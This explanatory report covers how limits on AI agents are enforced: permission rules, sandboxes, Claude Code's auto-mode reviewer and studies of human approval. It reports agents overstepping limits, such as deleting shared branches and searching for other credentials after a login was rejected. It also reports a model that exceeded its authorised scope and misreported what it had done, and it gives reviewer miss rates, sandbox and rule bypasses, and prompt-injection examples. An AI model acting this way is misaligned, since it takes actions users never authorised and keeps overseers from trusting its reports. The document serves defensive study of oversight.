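Anthropic keeps an internal log of incidents in which its agents misbehaved. Some show what Anthropic calls overeager behaviour, in which the agent understands the user's goal and tries to help but goes beyond what the user would approve. An agent that makes an honest mistake instead misjudges what an action will affect, for example by deleting a shared resource that it believes exists only for testing. Overeager actions are hard to catch because they look like ordinary problem-solving.

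In one case adapted from the log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". Branches are separate lines of work in a software project, stored on the user's own computer or on a shared server. The agent listed the branches on the server and issued a command to delete those that matched a pattern, though the user may have meant only the local ones. Another user said "cancel my job", meaning a program running on a shared group of computers. The agent looked up the jobs there and tried to delete the one with the closest name, which could have belonged to somebody else.

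Under Anthropic's act-first sample, Claude should use tools to discover missing details instead of guessing. The agent in the second case did query the system, but the list showed only which jobs existed, not which one the user meant. A disputes agent could make the same error if a cardholder complained about "the hotel charge" and the file contained two. The file would show the dates and amounts of both, but only the cardholder or the clerk could say which was in dispute.

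In a third case, a system rejected an agent's login partway through a task. The agent then searched settings and configuration files for other credentials that might work, without asking whether it could use them. At a bank, an agent issuing a refund might find that its access to the payment system has expired and use an employee's credential from a shared folder. Even if the refund were correct, the agent would have exceeded its authorised scope, and the payment log would show the wrong person making the payment.

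Anthropic's sample instruction for actions like these encourages Claude to take local, reversible steps but requires it to ask before doing anything destructive, hard to reverse or visible to others. It also forbids bypassing a safety check to get around an obstacle. The instruction clearly covers deleting the branches. It is less clear whether it covers searching for credentials, because reading a file destroys nothing and isn't visible to others. A list of dangerous actions can miss a harmless-looking step that leads to one, so the bank would also need to tell the agent which credentials belong to the task. Anthropic built its automated reviewer partly to block overeager actions that the agent attempts anyway.

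### Training and the GPT-6.1 Astra decision

Training sets how assertive a model is by default, and a prompt adjusts that default, which can change with each new version. OpenAI designed GPT-6 Astra to collaborate better, so it is more likely than earlier models to ask a question when the answer could materially change the outcome. Some users found that it stopped when they expected it to continue, so the guide contains many samples for making it act.

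The next version went too far in the other direction. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in late September after internal tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model tended to go beyond the scope of its authorised tasks without checking back. It also behaved more deceptively than its predecessor and, in some tests, did not accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

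Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the same model was better at avoiding "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is complete. But it could also continue without permission and use outside tools or services even when that was unsafe. Jain said it was difficult to balance staying in scope with pushing through obstacles. The model may have overstepped because training that rewards finishing a task also rewards getting past obstacles, including deliberate limits. OpenAI had not established the cause when it announced the decision.

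Neither report gives the rate at which the model exceeded its scope, so the size of the problem is unknown. But the episode shows that the same update can make a model better at finishing tasks and worse at respecting limits. Overreach combined with inaccurate reporting is especially awkward for a bank. If the agent refunds a charge without authority and leaves this out of its summary, the clerk who reads the summary will have no reason to look further.

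OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months later, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). When the user's intent is unclear, this version may propose a next step and wait for confirmation. These changes between versions make prompts hard to reuse. A bank might have told GPT-6 Astra to "bias towards action" because the model asked too many questions. The same prompt would have given GPT-6.1 Astra encouragement it didn't need. Anthropic similarly advises developers to re-check a technique it measured on one model before applying it to another.

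### What an instruction can guarantee

Anthropic says the sample text it recommends for payments "guides Claude and doesn't enforce anything", so it also recommends that a person approve each call to any tool that can move money. The bank's threshold setting departs from this advice by paying small refunds before anyone has looked at them. The bank might have good reasons to accept that risk, but it couldn't cite the sample text as a safeguard.

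An instruction can also interfere with a control in the harness. Suppose the bank used the approval setting and added Anthropic's payments text unchanged. The clerk sees an approval prompt only when the agent calls the refund tool, but the text forbids the agent from sending any payment, even one it is otherwise allowed to send. The agent would not call the tool, and the clerk would have nothing to approve. Anthropic's solution is either to add a separate tool that only queues a payment for a person to release, or to remove the two sentences that forbid payments and keep the human approval.

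Even a well-tested instruction can only change how often an agent asks, waits or objects. An instruction that worked in 990 of 1,000 test cases could still fail in the next one, particularly one unlike those tested. The harness can enforce the $50 limit, but it only compares amounts and account numbers, so it can't tell that "sort out the gym payments" has three possible meanings. If a $45 refund passes every check, the bank still depends on the model to notice that it should ask.

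## How are limits on an agent's actions enforced?

The bank can apply limits at several points between the model's output and the outside world. Before the agent starts, the bank chooses which credentials the agent holds and what its computer can reach. When the agent requests an action, the harness checks the request against a set of rules, and a person or a second model may then review it. The bank can also cap spending and steps for the whole run, and use a stop control to end it.

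Claude Code is a good example to study in detail because Anthropic documents each of these layers. Anthropic's toolkit for building other agents has the same permission modes, so the bank could run its card-dispute agent on much the same software.

### Credentials and sandboxes

A credential is a strong limit because the system that receives it enforces the limit. If the disputes agent's credential covers only the card in the open case, the payment system will reject a refund to any other card, even if the model requested it and the harness let it through. But the credential doesn't prevent an unjustified refund to the right card.

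An agent can also get credentials that nobody meant to give it, because the programs it starts normally inherit the access keys in its session. The release notes in *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.83* list an option that withholds Anthropic and cloud provider credentials from the commands the agent runs.

A sandbox is an isolated environment in which the operating system limits which files a command can change and which network addresses it can reach. It limits access rather than autonomy, and it applies however the model writes the command. By default, sandboxed commands in Claude Code have no network access. In auto mode, Claude lists the addresses a command needs, and if the reviewer approves the list, the sandbox lets that command alone reach those addresses.

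A sandbox does not prevent harm inside its boundary. A sandboxed command can still delete the folder the agent is working in. The disputes agent needs access to the payment system, and a sandbox does not check whether a refund is correct.

The default settings also let some commands run outside the sandbox. Claude Code can retry a sandboxed command outside it, and an existing allow rule can approve that retry without a prompt. A strict mode turns the retry off. If the sandbox cannot start, Claude Code runs commands without it unless the developer has chosen to make it exit instead. A bank that wanted to rely on the sandbox would need both stricter settings.

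### Deny, ask and allow

A permission rule names a tool and, optionally, a pattern that calls to the tool must match. A deny rule blocks a matching call, an ask rule sends it to a person, and an allow rule lets it run. Anthropic's sample settings allow the commands that check and test code. They deny a common command for fetching web addresses and any reading of the files where projects usually keep secrets.

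Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and the first match decides, even if a later rule is more specific. In Anthropic's example, a rule that denies every command to Amazon's cloud service also blocks a harmless listing command that an allow rule names. Administrators can therefore rely on a deny rule to hold whatever the allow rules say, but they can't combine the two to deny everything except certain commands.

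A deny rule for an entire tool removes that tool from the model's context. A narrower rule leaves the tool available but blocks any matching call the model makes.

Like the rule against reading a file, a rule against a command can be bypassed, because it matches text and the same command can be written in many ways. Besides the sandbox, Anthropic recommends a hook, which is the developer's own program that inspects the full call before it runs.

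The bank would also need a hook for its $50 threshold, unless it built the threshold into the refund tool. A Claude Code rule can match an exact value or a text pattern, but it can't test whether a number is greater than 50.

With a hook, the bank could state its limit as a formal policy, a condition that software evaluates the same way every time. The policy might allow a refund only if it goes to the account in the case and brings the case's total refunds to no more than $50. Checking the total would catch the four $45 refunds that could pass separate checks. The bank could also test the policy on thousands of invented calls before using it.

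Most written security instructions are harder to turn into rules. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) compares Claude Code's built-in controls with the security instructions that developers write in CLAUDE.md, a project's file of standing instructions for Claude. An automated classifier found a matching control for 16.6% of the instructions. In a check against 180 human-labelled examples, only 35% of the classifier's matches were correct, so 16.6% is too high and the true share may be nearer 6%.

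Some of these instructions, such as "never commit secrets", concern the content of files, which a permission pattern doesn't inspect. Others depend on meaning or on the state of a system. For example, the bank couldn't express "Refund only if the evidence supports the cardholder" as a condition on amounts and account numbers.

### Permission modes

When no rule settles a call, the permission mode determines what happens. Claude Code has six:

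| Mode | What runs without asking | What happens to other actions |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Reading project files and running read-only commands | A person answers an approval prompt |
| Accept edits | The same, plus edits and basic file commands in the working folder | A person answers an approval prompt |
| Plan | Reading and exploring in order to write a plan | Edits wait until a person approves the plan |
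| Auto | Reading, and edits in the working folder | An automated reviewer allows or blocks them |
| Don't ask | What Manual runs without asking, plus actions approved in advance | Claude Code refuses them |
| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything | Deny rules still block and ask rules still prompt |

Despite its name, "don't ask" is one of the strictest modes, because it refuses any action for which the agent would otherwise have to ask for approval. It suits unattended jobs whose steps the developer knows in advance. Anthropic recommends the bypass mode only for isolated environments, because it offers no protection against prompt injection or unintended actions.

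*Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) compares Claude Code with OpenAI's Codex on a data task. Codex has separate settings for write access and approvals, so the researchers let it write in its workspace and set approvals to "never". They ran Claude Code with permission prompts skipped. Neither agent had to ask for approval, but Codex's settings still limited where it could write, while Claude Code's flag did not. The researchers could have added a sandbox to Claude Code too, since it works independently of the permission mode. "Runs without approvals" therefore does not fully describe either product. Codex also offers a Full Access mode and an Auto-review mode, which is its counterpart to Claude Code's auto mode.

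### Auto mode becomes the default

Auto mode began as a research preview on 24 March 2026 and became generally available on 10 July, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). In August, Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from the 14th. Enterprise customers and those using Claude through the API or a cloud provider still had to opt in.

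On 28 September, auto mode became the default starting mode for terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan and provider, according to Anthropic's changelog. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) confirms this in a check dated 12 November. Sessions still start in Manual mode if they run with no person present or if the organisation uses Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health privacy law.

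If a bank adopted Claude Code earlier in the year and never set a mode, its programmers' sessions may therefore start in auto mode after an update. Its administrators can choose another default or disable auto mode.

Besides changing permissions, auto mode nudges Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, unless the user's prompt clearly calls for them. If the disputes agent ran in auto mode, it might be less likely to ask which gym payments the cardholder wanted back.

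### How the automated reviewer decides

Auto mode sorts actions into three tiers. The first contains tools that can't change anything, such as file search, and actions that match the user's narrow allow rules. The second contains edits inside the project folder, which programmers can inspect later and undo. Actions in these two tiers usually run without review. The third tier contains everything else, including most commands, web requests, outside tools and changes elsewhere on the computer. These actions go to the reviewer.

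Some users have allow rules that let the agent run any program. Auto mode suspends these rules because otherwise the commands most able to cause damage would bypass the reviewer.

The reviewer works in two stages. First it gives a quick yes or no, without reasoning, and leans towards blocking. If it flags the action, it examines the same material again and reasons step by step. Most harmless actions pass the first stage and skip the slower second one.

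In the March design, the reviewer saw the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations or the results of its calls. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent couldn't persuade the reviewer to make a bad decision. It removed the results because hostile instructions usually enter through them. When Anthropic included both, the reviewer did worse on overeager actions. With only the tool calls, the reviewer missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked some actions that users had plainly requested. The current version also reads CLAUDE.md.

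The reviewer loses some useful information this way. If an agent tries to cancel a job whose number the user never mentioned, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked the number up or made it up. Anthropic accepts this for coding, where the user's messages usually describe the task. The loss would matter more in the disputes team, where most of the evidence arrives in tool results. The reviewer would see the clerk's request to handle the case and the agent's request to refund $45, but not the cancellation email that justifies the refund. The bank could reduce the problem with a Claude Code feature that lets a developer's software add a note to a tool result for the reviewer to read, which might give the disputed amount from the bank's own records.

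The agent itself still reads the results, so a separate scan looks for hidden instructions in them and warns the agent about anything suspicious. The reviewer also checks any work the agent delegates to a second agent. It checks at the hand-over because the second agent receives the instruction as if a user had written it, so the task would look fully authorised from then on.

### What an organisation can change in the reviewer

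Most of the reviewer's instructions are fixed, but they have slots for the trusted environment, the actions to block and the exceptions. By default, the trusted environment is little more than the project the user is working on. Organisations can add their own code repositories, storage and internal websites. They write these entries in plain English, and Anthropic suggests they describe their infrastructure as they would to a new engineer.

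The block rules now come in two kinds. Hard blocks apply whatever the user says, and the built-in one covers sending data outside the organisation. Soft blocks can be lifted by an exception or an explicit request, but the request must describe the exact action. For example, the agent may overwrite a shared branch's history if the user says "force-push this branch", but not if the user only says "clean up the repo".

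Users can also state a limit in conversation, such as "don't push", and the reviewer will block matching actions. But the reviewer rereads the conversation at each check, so the limit can be lost if Claude Code shortens a long conversation and drops that message. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for limits that must be guaranteed.

An organisation can also weaken the reviewer by accident. If an administrator writes a list of soft blocks and omits the placeholder for the built-in ones, none of the built-in soft blocks apply. The defaults also change. In March they blocked an agent from pushing code directly to a project's main branch, but they now allow it. A bank that had relied on the March default would need to add an ask rule.

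Anthropic's auto mode pauses after three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session, and a person has to decide on the next action. Administrators can't change these limits. In the March design, an unattended run ended when it reached either limit. In the current version, an unattended agent keeps working, though the blocked action doesn't run. If the bank wanted someone to look at repeated blocks during an overnight run, it would need to build its own alert.

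### How often the reviewer is wrong

A reviewer can make two kinds of error. Its miss rate is the share of dangerous actions that it lets through, and its false-block rate is the share of harmless actions that it stops. Anthropic measured both in March 2026:

| | False blocks, 10,000 real tool calls | Misses, 52 real overeager actions | Misses, 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
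| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes nearly all of the false blocks but lets more of the dangerous actions through. The first stage alone would block about one harmless call in twelve, and users might switch the reviewer off. Adding the second stage reduces this to about one in 250, and the agent can usually find another way to do the same thing.

The 17% miss rate covers only dangerous actions, which are a small share of what an agent does. It is based on about nine misses among 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic found these actions in sessions where an employee had refused them or somebody had flagged them afterwards. The sample therefore excludes overeager actions that nobody noticed, which the reviewer might be worse at catching.

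In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. This kind of error is worrying for a bank, where whether somebody authorised a payment often matters more than whether it looks unusual.

Apollo Research, an AI safety company, later tested the reviewer by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of the results to strengthen the reviewer, mainly by giving it more information about the environment. Apollo then tested it again, including on attacks Anthropic had never seen. Of these unseen attacks, the reviewer caught about half of the ones it had missed before and missed about 2% of the ones it had caught. Anthropic reports that the miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. The improvement on unseen attacks is the best evidence that the changes did more than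 fix known examples. The 7% can't be compared with the 17% from March, because Apollo designed its attacks to find weaknesses, while the March actions came from ordinary work.

In a prompt injection evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, no attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while about 6% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex's Auto-review mode. The reviewer may have contributed little to the Claude result, since attacks on the latest Claude models almost never succeeded in bypass mode either. OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the comparison.

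The March error rates came from a reviewer that ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The reviewer now runs on Claude Sonnet 5 by default, so the current rates may differ. Anthropic argues that auto mode is safer than relying on a typical user to answer approval prompts, but still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

### Whose settings take priority

Claude Code settings can come from the user, the project or the organisation. Anthropic's *Deploy managed settings* explains that the organisation's managed settings override all the others, except in a few cases where a stricter value from a lower level still applies. Its sample policy blocks access to secret files, turns off bypass mode and makes Claude Code ignore any permission rules that users or projects have written.

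Claude Code restricts what a project's settings can do, because they may come with code that someone else wrote. These settings can't start a session in auto mode or bypass mode, add exceptions to the reviewer's rules, or loosen a sandbox that the organisation requires.

Claude Code combines the organisation's entries in the reviewer's rules with the user's instead of applying the usual ranking, so a user's exception can override one of the organisation's soft blocks. If the bank listed "do not restart the payments server" as a soft block, a programmer could add an exception that permits the restart, without removing the bank's entry. For actions that must never run, Anthropic directs organisations to use deny rules in managed settings, which apply before the reviewer runs.

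Which policy Claude Code enforces also depends on how the bank delivers it. If the bank sets one policy in Anthropic's admin console and its security team installs another on employees' computers, Claude Code by default applies the console policy and ignores nearly all of the other without warning. An administrator can check which policy is in force with a status command, or tell Claude Code to merge the two. Sessions that run in Anthropic's cloud don't read policies installed on employees' computers.

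### Budgets, step limits and stopping

*From Trajectories to Differentiated Skills* (2026), a study of self-improving agents, ran Claude Code in bypass mode with a limit of 60 turns on some tests and 250 on another. A turn limit ends a run in which the agent keeps repeating itself, but it doesn't restrict what the agent can do on its first turn.

Organisations can also limit how much they spend on running the model. Anthropic offers a gateway, a server through which a company's staff connect to Claude, that can cap each developer's monthly spending. Anthropic added shared budgets for groups in October 2026. An agent could still refund thousands of dollars while using very little of its budget, so the bank would have to limit payments in the refund tool or the payment system.

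A stop control lets a person end a run. In Claude Code's VS Code extension, users can stop each running agent or background task separately. The version for Slack, a workplace messaging app, has a Stop button and posts the name of whoever pressed it, so the team has a record. Stopping an agent prevents further actions but can't recover a refund the bank has already sent.

Stopping every agent at once is harder through managed settings. Claude Code checks for changes to settings from Anthropic's console every hour and for changes to device policies every 30 minutes, and disabling auto mode only returns sessions to manual approval. If the disputes agent were paying wrong refunds, the bank would do better to revoke the agent's payment credential, which would block new payments even if the harness had stopped responding.

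### Four tool calls under one set of rules

Suppose the bank gives the disputes agent a credential that works only for the card in the open case, and then sets these rules:

- **Deny** any refund above $500.
- **Ask** the clerk about any other refund above $50.
- **Allow** the agent to read the open case and to make refunds of up to $50.
- **Send** everything else to the automated reviewer.

A hook compares the amounts, since ordinary Claude Code rules can't. The agent then makes four tool calls on different cases:

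1. **It requests a $38 refund for a parking charge.** The allow rule matches, so the harness makes the payment. Neither the clerk nor the reviewer sees it first.
2. **It requests a $620 refund for a hotel.** The deny rule matches, so the harness refuses and the clerk gets no approval prompt. The agent can report the refusal, but somebody with the authority to pay $620 must do it outside the agent.
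3. **It requests a $45 refund but gives the wrong card number.** The allow rule matches because it considers only the amount. The harness sends the request, and the payment system rejects it because the credential doesn't cover that card.
4. **It tries to email the whole case file to the merchant.** None of the first three rules matches, so the call goes to the reviewer. The reviewer sees that the clerk asked the agent to deal with the case, and that the agent wants to send a cardholder's records to an outside address. It should block the email, because the clerk's request didn't authorise that.

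If the reviewer wrongly allowed the email, nothing else in these rules would stop it. The bank could avoid depending on the reviewer here by giving the agent an email tool that can write only to the cardholder and can't attach files.

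## Does human approval catch dangerous actions?

Under the bank's approval setting, a wrong refund goes out only if the agent requests it and the clerk approves it. The clerk is a good safeguard if she reads each request and recognises the bad ones. Several 2026 studies examined how often people do this with AI agents, and the results are discouraging.

### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic ran the largest experiment and published it in August 2026, in the announcement that made auto mode the default. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment set up for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed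 text changed, so approving it couldn't do any damage.

The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Their miss rates were therefore about 86% and 11%. Anthropic also compared the two decisions on each command:

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
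| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Having a person check whatever the reviewer allows would have helped very little in this study, because the testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the reviewer missed. A person who knew she was the last check and saw far fewer prompts might do better.

Refusals also became rarer as sessions went on. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's block rate stayed flat. Tiredness or habit is the obvious explanation, but some of the fall could reflect who was still answering prompts by then. People who click quickly may reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, and Anthropic doesn't explain how the vendor chose the moment for the swap.

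### Would the result hold outside the test?

Anthropic was testing its own product and published the result to justify changing that product. It doesn't list the dangerous commands or explain who chose them. If the commands closely matched the reviewer's block rules, the software had an advantage. Anthropic also gives no false-block rate for this study, and a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Blocking everything is an unlikely explanation for the result, because the false-block rate in March was 0.4%, although Anthropic measured that rate on an earlier version and different actions.

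The artificial setting could have made the testers more or less careful than usual. They had no code of their own to lose, and some may have reasoned that a destructive command could do little harm in a test environment. But people usually take more care when they know they are being evaluated. Chance is a smaller worry because, with 1,053 testers, the margin of error on the 13.6% is about two percentage points.

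An independently funded experiment suggests that the share of dangerous actions people catch depends heavily on the situation. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people who did not work in software supervised a simulated agent through a day of email, travel and shopping. The agent proposed 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the user's goals. The 34 participants who had to allow or deny every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching ones.

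That is far better than 13.6%, but the task was easier in some ways. More than a third of the actions were overreach, so participants soon had reason to expect it. Each prompt also described the action in plain language, with the data, recipient or amount involved. But the actions were less clear-cut. Nearly everyone let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, while about four in five stopped it from announcing publicly that the user was travelling. About a third let it read the user's recent bank transactions, which the task did not require.

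Even in these conditions, people let through about two in five of the actions they should have stopped. A clerk who approves refunds all day probably works in conditions closer to those of Anthropic's testers, because most of the requests she sees will be fine.

### What approval rates can show

People approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in ordinary use. This alone doesn't show carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if that share of commands were harmless. Anthropic accepts that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. The tester study is better evidence because everyone in it faced a command they should have refused.

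Many users skip some or all approval prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start in bypass mode. As of June 2026, 62% of users had either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. About half of active command-line users had written rules that let some shell commands run unasked, and many of these rules were broad enough to let the agent run almost any program. A user with such a rule may still appear to be working under manual approval.

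Developers' own accounts are consistent with this. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 people who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without looking closely. The share was lowest for reading secret or sensitive files (21%) and highest for using the internet and outside tools (36%). The sample was not representative and people were describing their own habits, so the true figures could be higher or lower.

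Surprisingly, a developer's general carefulness seemed to matter little. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 67% of the others, but this difference is not reliable. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions this way than those who didn't (70% against 43%). Wu and colleagues suggest that heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more actions, though the gap remained after they allowed for how often and how long people had used agents. A bank therefore can't assume that its most careful clerks will also be careful with approval prompts, or that a talk about the risks will change their habits.

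### Harm in flagged sessions

To look for actual harm, Anthropic also had a model grade sessions from May to June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. The model scored the severity of any harm from 0 to 10 and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A score of 7 meant harm on the level of deleting rows from a live database. Harm of at least that severity that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions under manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Auto mode had the lower rate at every severity level Anthropic tested.

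These percentages are much weaker evidence than the tester study. Users chose their own mode, so those in auto mode may have had different skills or given the agent different work. A model did the grading, and Anthropic doesn't report how often people would have agreed with it.

Differences in flagging could also produce the gap. Suppose 63 sessions in each mode involved serious harm, and the safety systems flagged all of them along with enough false alarms to bring the totals to 1,000 sessions in manual mode and 2,600 in auto mode. The share of flagged sessions involving serious harm would then be 6.3% in manual mode and 2.4% in auto mode, even though the number of harmful sessions was the same. Anthropic doesn't publish the counts needed to rule this out.

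The results still support the finding that people miss most dangerous commands when these are rare among routine prompts, and that the automated reviewer missed far fewer of the same commands. But the exact 13.6% figure should not be applied to other kinds of work, and the claim that auto mode more than halves serious harm in real use remains unproven. The results also don't show that an automated reviewer would spot an unjustified refund better than a trained clerk. These limits matter more now that Anthropic is extending auto mode beyond coding. In October it announced that most Claude apps would start in auto mode on several plans, but noted that its safety data covers only Claude Code.

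### Attention and automation

Psychologists had described similar lapses long before AI agents existed. Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system proposes instead of checking it. Habituation is the gradual loss of attention to a signal that keeps recurring. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which people paid limited attention to the permissions that Android apps requested, and took less notice of security warnings after seeing them repeatedly.

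In a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey examined how people perform when automation works and when it fails and they have to step in. As machines took over more of the work, people performed better while everything functioned, but they handled failures worse and knew less about what was going on. The harm was most likely once a system chose actions as well as analysing information.

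Other experiments had similar results. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025), participants did a simulated air traffic control task in which the software sometimes failed to resolve a conflict between aircraft. Those with less automation resolved the missed conflicts faster. *An Occupational Safety and Health Perspective on Human in Control and AI* describes earlier work by Kaber and Endsley, who tested ten levels of automation. Performance was best at fairly low levels, and higher levels made it harder for people to recover from failures.

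Anthropic's testers had the final say on each command and still missed most of the dangerous ones, even though an agent that asks before every action has little autonomy. Less automation may have helped people in the older experiments because they did part of the task themselves and so had to understand it, while a person can answer an approval prompt without understanding the task. If that is right, the clerk may notice more errors under the draft-only setting, where she enters each refund by hand, than under the approval setting. The older experiments can only suggest this, because none of them involved AI agents.

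### Watching instead of approving

Experienced users often stop approving individual actions and watch the agent's work instead. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let every action run without approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with about 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns to about 9%. A turn is the work Claude does between starting and stopping.

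Anthropic sees this as a change in how people supervise, not neglect. That is plausible, but the figures don't show whether the interruptions stop anything dangerous. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, and the next, at 17%, was that Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. The survey by Wu and colleagues offers slightly more direct evidence, since 34% of developers named an imminent risky or destructive command among their reasons for stepping in.

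Anthropic argues from its findings that regulators shouldn't require people to approve every action. It sells agents, so it benefits if such rules stay loose. But the tester study gives its reasoning some support. In that study, a prompt for each command gave people control, but they rarely used that control well.

Watching an agent works only if there is time to intervene, and a refund takes only one tool call. Anthropic notes that software is unusually easy to test and review before release, and that the shift towards watching may be slower in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it. In the disputes team, watching could suit the long period when the agent gathers evidence, but the bank would still need to stop a wrong payment before it goes out.

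### Fewer and larger decisions

If attention fades with repetition, the simplest remedy is to ask less often. The fall from 17% to 5% in the tester study supports this, but fewer prompts didn't improve decisions in Yan's experiment. For a second group, a model allowed 8 of the 18 actions by itself and sent each participant the other 10, including all 7 that went too far. These participants blocked 53.9% of the overreaching actions, no better than the group that saw every action. The sessions lasted only about 11 minutes, which may have been too short for fatigue to matter.

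A third group in the same experiment set rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the overreach they were asked about. Overall, they blocked only about 40% of the overreach. Yan assigned some later recruits to this group without randomising, so the comparison is imperfect, but it gives the bank a reason not to treat "ask the clerk" as a safe default for everything.

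The content of approval prompts may matter as much as their number. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging users' files. Weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let actions run without asking, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information (a few reports involved both). For example, a prompt that shows "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code that file contains. Simon Willison, an independent developer, gave a similar example in August 2026. In it, a package's instructions tell the agent to fetch some files with a command that secretly sends data elsewhere. He doubted that any version of auto mode could prevent this.

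*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares what products show their users. The most informative displays are plans and diffs (line-by-line views of the changes to a file), but most approval prompts in current products show one line with a raw command. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected diffs were less likely to approve four sensitive kinds of action without close review. This may only mean that careful people look at diffs, although a general habit of careful code review showed no such link.

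Plans also seem to draw more scrutiny. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. People often reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the 39% isn't a rate of caught dangers, but it does show that people will disagree when they have something substantial to judge. In a separate experiment that Salerno and colleagues describe, 48 participants preferred checkpoints during a task to a single confirmation at the end, but this preference doesn't show that checkpoints help people catch more errors.

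In the gym dispute, the clerk could approve both refunds and the letter in a single proposal instead of answering three prompts. If the proposal appeared beside the cancellation email, she could judge whether the refunds were justified, which she can't do from an amount and a case number. But one careless click would then approve all three actions. To prevent the agent from changing the sum after approval, the harness would have to permit only the refunds and the letter in the proposal and ask again about anything else.

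### Time and authority to refuse

Close review takes effort, and people often have to fit it around other work. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, and found that how closely they checked an agent depended partly on time pressure, trust, the importance of the task and the consequences of the action. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 83% of respondents said agents reduced their workload, but 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding.

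Reviewers with more time would probably refuse more of the requests they should refuse, but none of these studies gave people different amounts of time and compared the results. There is even less evidence on how reviewers' authority affects their decisions. A clerk has a reason to click "allow" if their manager counts closed cases, or if they need a supervisor's permission to refuse. The bank could remove both pressures cheaply, so it may be worth doing without waiting for an experiment.

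### What oversight costs a bank

Careful review takes a lot of staff time. At the roughly eight seconds per action that Yan's participants spent, one clerk could decide on a day's 1,000 refunds in just over two hours. At two minutes each, long enough to open the evidence, the work would take 33 hours, or about four full-time clerks.

Articles on AI in banking often repeat that human oversight makes up 70 to 75% of an agent's variable running costs. The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, an opinion piece by an executive at the database company MongoDB, uses the figure to argue that requiring approval for everything can cancel out the savings from automation. The Tribune's *Agentic AI could strengthen financial-crime prevention, but governance, cost hurdles limit adoption* quotes it from a report on financial crime by the consulting firm McKinsey. The figure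 comes from McKinsey in both articles, so they aren't independent evidence for it.

McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off*, from mid-2026, puts human oversight at about three-quarters of the variable cost of an agent that performs a customer service task in banking. The text that the model reads and writes accounts for another 20 to 25%. McKinsey doesn't explain how it reached these shares or how many banks it looked at. The shares also leave out fixed costs, such as cloud infrastructure and the data scientists who maintain the agent, so oversight makes up a smaller share of the agent's total cost.

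Oversight can make up a large share of the total cost without being too expensive. If the price of running the model halved, that share would rise even though the bank spent no more on oversight. In McKinsey's own example of opening a bank account, two to four teams of people oversee the work, and the total cost per customer still falls from about $50–150 to $10–30.

### Reviewing a sample

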